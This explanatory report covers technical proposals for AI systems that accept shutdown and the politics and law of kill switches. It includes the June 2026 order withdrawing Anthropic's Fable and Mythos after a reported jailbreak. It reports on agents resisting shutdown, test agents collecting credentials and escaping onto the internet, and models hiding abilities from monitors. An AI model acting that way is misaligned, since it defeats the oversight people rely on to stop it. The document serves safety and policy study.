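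Thorstad replies that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and that a request can change what it does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. An urgent demand for a shutdown is also evidence of danger, since the people making it probably know of one. An agent that cares about their wishes will take that evidence into account.

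This is a fair objection to the claim Thorstad is criticizing, that capable agents will resist shutdown even when they are about to cause a catastrophe. It is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on being able to stop the agent, because it depends on the agent interpreting the request correctly and giving it enough weight, and a faulty agent may do neither.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

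In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the assumption that the agent has preferences between every pair of options, and training it to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Whether the refund agent is going to stop at nine or at midnight, it prefers to pay more correct refunds by then. But it has no preference between paying ten refunds by nine and paying a thousand by midnight.

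People's preferences have gaps like this too. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet be unable to choose between pistachio and either one. If they valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, they would choose mint with chips over pistachio.

To train such an agent, developers give it less reward when it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown, so it learns to vary that time at random. Thornley argues that the resulting agent would act as if it were certain it couldn't affect when it is shut down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a similar, older idea, in which the agent behaves as if it would never be shut down. Thornley offers the newer proposal as a third line of defence, in case an agent is neither fully aligned nor reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

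Thorstad objects that people often want an agent to keep running. Suppose the refund agent's server lease expires tonight, and the agent could renew it for $5 and serve a thousand customers tomorrow. An agent that is neutral about its lifespan won't spend the $5, and the loss can be as large as the work it would have done. This is a mild drawback for a refund shop, where a member of staff can renew the lease, but it would matter more for an agent that has to keep itself running far from any help.

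*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a different problem. An agent that considers each possible lifespan separately may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, and plan for the time afterwards.

### Obedience first, or shutdown as the goal

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. Ordinary scoring can't do this. If obeying a stop instruction is worth 1,000 points and each refund is worth one, the agent scores higher by stopping when 900 refunds are waiting, but by continuing when there are 1,100. A bigger bonus for obedience only raises the number of refunds needed for disobeying to score higher.

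In their scheme, the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers refunds only to break a tie. No number of refunds can make up for one disobeyed order. What counts as obedience depends on the instruction, so the agent has no reason to seek a shutdown that nobody has ordered. They acknowledge that this preference is simple to state but hard for a system to learn from examples of people's choices.

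Giving obedience to stop commands absolute priority causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If checking again for a stop command makes the agent even slightly more likely to notice one, the agent will always check again rather than pay a refund, and could keep checking for hours. Designers would have to treat very small differences in obedience as ties, and someone would have to decide how small those differences must be.

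Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that simply seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer therefore puts the off switch out of reach and gives the AI a useful task as its second-best goal. A system too weak to reach the switch does the task, while one capable enough to be dangerous can reach it and turns itself off.

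The off switch sits between a deliberately weak inner barrier and an outer barrier that is as strong as the designers can make it. Any worrying ability should give the AI a quick way through the inner barrier. For example, the designers could publish a web page that shuts the AI down if it ever visits the page. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026, would then use that access to switch itself off.

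Conitzer acknowledges that the idea depends on many conditions. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities must grow gradually enough for a moderately capable AI to trip the switch first. That AI must pursue shutdown as intended, without doing damage on the way. People must then stop building stronger systems, though they might prefer to strengthen the inner barrier and try again. A hospital could also come to depend on an AI that works for years before finding the switch. The idea may still be useful as Conitzer presents it, as an addition to other safeguards.

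### What developers tell their models

AI companies mostly rely on a less mathematical method. They write down how a model should behave and train it towards that description.

Since September 2025, OpenAI has instructed models in its Model Spec not to treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating credentials as goals in themselves. When a model works independently for a long time, the agreed limits on its work must include a time at which it stops work and winds down its sub-agents.

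In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly, but it shouldn't resist through deception, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident that it is right, since flawed training could have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. This directly addresses the problem of overconfidence in the off-switch game, where an agent accepts being switched off only while it has doubts.

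Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. This is close to the priority that Benavoli and colleagues recommend, though Microsoft states it in prose. The company hasn't yet trained models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

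A written rule shows what a developer intends, but a model may not follow it in every situation. OpenAI's rule was in place when its test agents collected credentials in July 2026, although these were research models running without the usual safeguards. Thornley's two doubts, about how general and how strong a trained aversion is, apply to all three documents.

A more hopeful view, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, is that training a model by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make its deference stable. A model that is mostly willing to accept correction would help people find and fix whatever resistance remains. This is plausible, but it depends on the first rounds of training making the model willing enough to help.

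### Why a stop shouldn't need the model's consent

All these remedies work only if the system has certain values or beliefs, and the clerk at the button can't check whether it does. The faults are also likely to occur together. A model that has been persuaded that fraudulent refunds are genuine may just as easily conclude that the order to stop is a mistake. Perez finds real progress in the engineering research on systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution.

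A stop outside the model, such as revoking the payment key, works whether the model complies, resists or is confused. It comes close to Carey's small verified module, since engineers can test a payment cut-off far more thoroughly than a model's values.

Training an AI system to accept being switched off is still worthwhile. A cooperative agent can finish a payment it has started, list its sub-agents and report which refunds are unconfirmed, so it reaches a safe state sooner. It also doesn't look for ways around the cut-off. If a copy is running on a server that nobody has identified, its willingness to stop when it receives the order may be the only safeguard left.

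A model's willingness to stop can also serve as a second layer of protection. Suppose the payment cut-off fails once in 230 attempts and the model ignores an order to stop once in 20. If these failures were independent, both would happen about once in 4,600 attempts. But a model that resists may also attack the cut-off, which would make both failures happen together far more often. The shop should therefore keep the cut-off where the agent can't reach it, and calculate its maximum loss assuming the model will refuse to stop.

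## Who may order an AI system stopped?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

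The company could easily switch the models off by no longer answering requests. The argument was about who could order it to do so and what they needed to know first. The refund shop can settle both questions with a staff rota, but nobody had settled them for a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On 11 June Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called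 officials.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not describe the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said "our hands were tied". The administration considered other companies' models less capable than Mythos, and therefore less dangerous, so it didn't restrict them.

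Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak, which found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

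Anthropic's later tests supported this. Amazon's report included one piece of code that exploited a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report.

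Both sides may have been partly right. Anthropic described what this jailbreak had unlocked, while officials seem to have worried about what a better one might unlock in a model with Mythos's abilities.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos for a group of American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

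### Four questions for any stop

Perez uses this episode to argue that a kill switch is an institution as well as a device. Any arrangement for stopping a system has to answer four questions:

| Question | In June 2026 | At the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | Anthropic could cut off everyone, but not foreigners alone | The clerk can revoke the payment key |
| Who may stop it? | Commerce used export law; Anthropic wanted a process set by statute | Anyone on duty |
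| On what evidence? | A report of a jailbreak, with no confirmed harm | Refunds above $10,000 in an hour |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Amazon, officials, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed | The clerk's to stop, an engineer's to restart |

A weak answer to one question can undermine the answers to the others. For example, an order about foreigners also cut Americans off from the models because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart.

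Perez thinks the dispute was mainly about who should have the final say on whether the model was safe. Anyone can see when an escalator has caught someone's clothing, but specialists who read the same jailbreak report disagreed about whether it showed any danger.

The legal authority was also uncertain, and Commerce didn't publish its basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

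Export law fits a physical chip better than an online service. The model stays on the company's servers, and users receive only its answers. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, because the controls had not traditionally covered it. A ban on foreign nationals could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

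### What the law provides now

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. That proportion slightly understates the law's coverage, because thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and others are company policies or technical standards without the force of law. The survey also leaves out general laws such as vehicle codes, and California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways without an AI statute. Even so, only three of the seven requirements, those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at a system that is already running.

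The EU's AI Act deals mainly with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and emergency medical triage. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to ensure that a person can halt such a system safely, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26(5), the deployer (the organisation using the system) must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. A hospital that suspects its triage system of endangering patients would have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

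The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. They probably won't cover the refund shop's agent, since handling refunds isn't on the high-risk list.

No public authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires, but regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. A recall can include disabling systems already in use. Regulators can give the company up to fifteen working days to comply. OpenAI's agents took about one day to get back onto the internet after their tests resumed in July, so a regulator would have to set a far shorter deadline to stop an incident like that.

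The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which underlie many different products. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea has a more direct power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Anyone who receives such a request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

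However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no office dedicated to using it, would work in an emergency. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how companies might implement the shutdown, which suggests that the method is still unsettled.

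Perez thinks Vietnam divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of powerful models before release and expressly does not authorise mandatory ones. California and New York require developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but neither state can then order the model stopped. A Californian labelling rule comes closest. If a customer alters an AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours.

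A government can also get a company to comply without the legal power to compel it. Perez writes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request, though it objected. Companies that depend on federal contracts and approvals may find such requests hard to refuse.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July to give the federal government explicit power to order an AI system stopped. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects few companies to reach that figure. The refund shop wouldn't reach it,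 but the company that supplies its model might.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users or everyone, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
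- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the stop stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

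Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to disobey. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue from the model.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors present the bill as an answer to both the Fable dispute and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's text may not cover either. In Amazon's jailbreak, people got around Fable's safeguards, but there were no known deaths or damage and no sign that the model had resisted or hidden anything, so the jailbreak doesn't clearly match any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

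The Hugging Face attack fits the description of an AI system escaping control, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its agents at the time. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's servers. It would still have to show that the bill covers research models that OpenAI hadn't released. Congress could fix both problems by covering any model that acts outside its developer's computers.

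Perez credits the bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running system, but notes that it sets no order for applying the measures. It also includes no expiry date for a stop and no conditions for restarting. In June the government and Anthropic worked out a staged restart, although no law required one.

### Other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act has not become law. Feldgoise and colleagues list two other bills among recent kill-switch proposals, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Tom Kean in the House. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

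On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order directs the state's own agencies, so a binding duty on AI companies would normally need a law as well.

The Stop Rogue AI Act takes a different approach. It aims to ensure that businesses and federal agencies can find and stop dangerous agents in their own networks, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which needs to act against agents before anyone knows whose they are. Some companies already ask their AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in contracts, TechTarget reports. The refund shop could do the same.

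Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* on 14 September that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", and a British switch couldn't stop American companies from developing more powerful models. But it could stop a dangerous system running in a British data centre, or cut off British users' access to a foreign one, which is a good reason to have one.

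### Why not leave it to the companies?

The main argument for giving a public authority this power is that a company gains from keeping its system running while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a fault in a model has a 10% chance of doing $200 million of damage, of which the company would pay $10 million. Withdrawing the model would cost the company $3 million and its customers another $5 million. Withdrawal is worthwhile overall because it costs $8 million and prevents an expected $20 million of harm. But the company would spend $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, so it will keep the model running if it considers only its own money.

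Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a similar point to Hall, saying that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even when they could easily build one. Making the company pay for all the damage would correct the incentive in principle. But victims may struggle to prove what caused their losses, a court case comes too late for anyone who has died, and the company may not have $200 million.

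Companies sometimes pause work voluntarily. In August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking, so it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. But pausing internal work costs much less than withdrawing a product from paying customers. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide for delaying or withholding a model, but none provides for halting one already running.

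The public seems to want companies to be able to shut down their AI models. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring this. Voters could support that requirement without supporting a government's right to order a shutdown, which is the more controversial part of the bill.

### Could a government misuse it?

A government could use a stop power to punish a company it dislikes or help a rival, and the June order shows why people worry about this. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to declare it a supply-chain risk. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order, although Sacks denied any connection. The think tank CEPA objects that the government reviewed Fable before its release, then shut it down within a day of a corporate complaint. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing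 system because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

But a government may be able to stop an AI system even without a law written for that purpose. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* opposes the shutdown and calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. An order made under a statute with defined triggers, written reasons and quick court review would be easier to challenge. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denies that there was any jailbreak but still thinks the White House needs to be able to demand that a model go offline if there is a good reason.

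This reply works only if the new power replaces the old one. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't prevent Commerce from using export controls again, so an administration could still choose whichever route involved less scrutiny. Congress should close that gap if it wants the bill's protections to have much effect.

### How much evidence is enough?

Officials will often have little evidence when they order a stop, because they may have to act before anyone understands the fault. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI company every time somebody finds a vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim". All software has vulnerabilities, so such a rule would shut down most models.

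The case for a stop also depends on how much harm it would prevent. Withdrawing Fable prevents very little if attackers can get the same help from other models. Anthropic checked whether they could, quickly enough to report the result on the day of the order. An independent tester, such as Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could run the same comparison without the company's conflict of interest.

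Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale would help officials decide when to act, but companies that might face an order shouldn't be the only ones writing the scale.

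A law could also require more evidence the longer a stop lasts. For example, officials might order a 72-hour stop on a credible warning, then have to publish their reasons and persuade a judge to extend it. In June, this would have given testers three days to compare the models. If the case for the stop had proved weak, the stop would have ended then instead of after nearly three weeks.

### Who bears the cost of a mistaken order?

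The June order also affected customers abroad. Nolan reports that, according to the British MP Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that if others control a country's infrastructure, they can unplug it.

The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the harm a shutdown could cause. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should favour narrow restrictions over complete shutdowns. Officials must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but the bill doesn't expressly require them to do so when they issue an emergency order. Only the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, even though a hospital that depends on the model may have more to lose and know better what a shutdown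 would do to its patients.

### Models that nobody can recall

A shutdown order has little effect on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In an article on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu accepts that the bill as written wouldn't affect such models and calls them a difficult problem. Once a company has released one, it can't fix or withdraw the copies. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report. The government couldn't have taken Kimi away from everyone, as it could with Fable.

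A power to stop AI systems is worth having even though it can't stop every copy of an open-weight model. Officials could order a cloud company to stop running a dangerous open-weight model, which would cut off many users who lack powerful computers of their own. The order wouldn't stop determined attackers with their own hardware. Against them, governments have to rely on testing a model before its release, when the developer can still keep it private, and on fixing the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.
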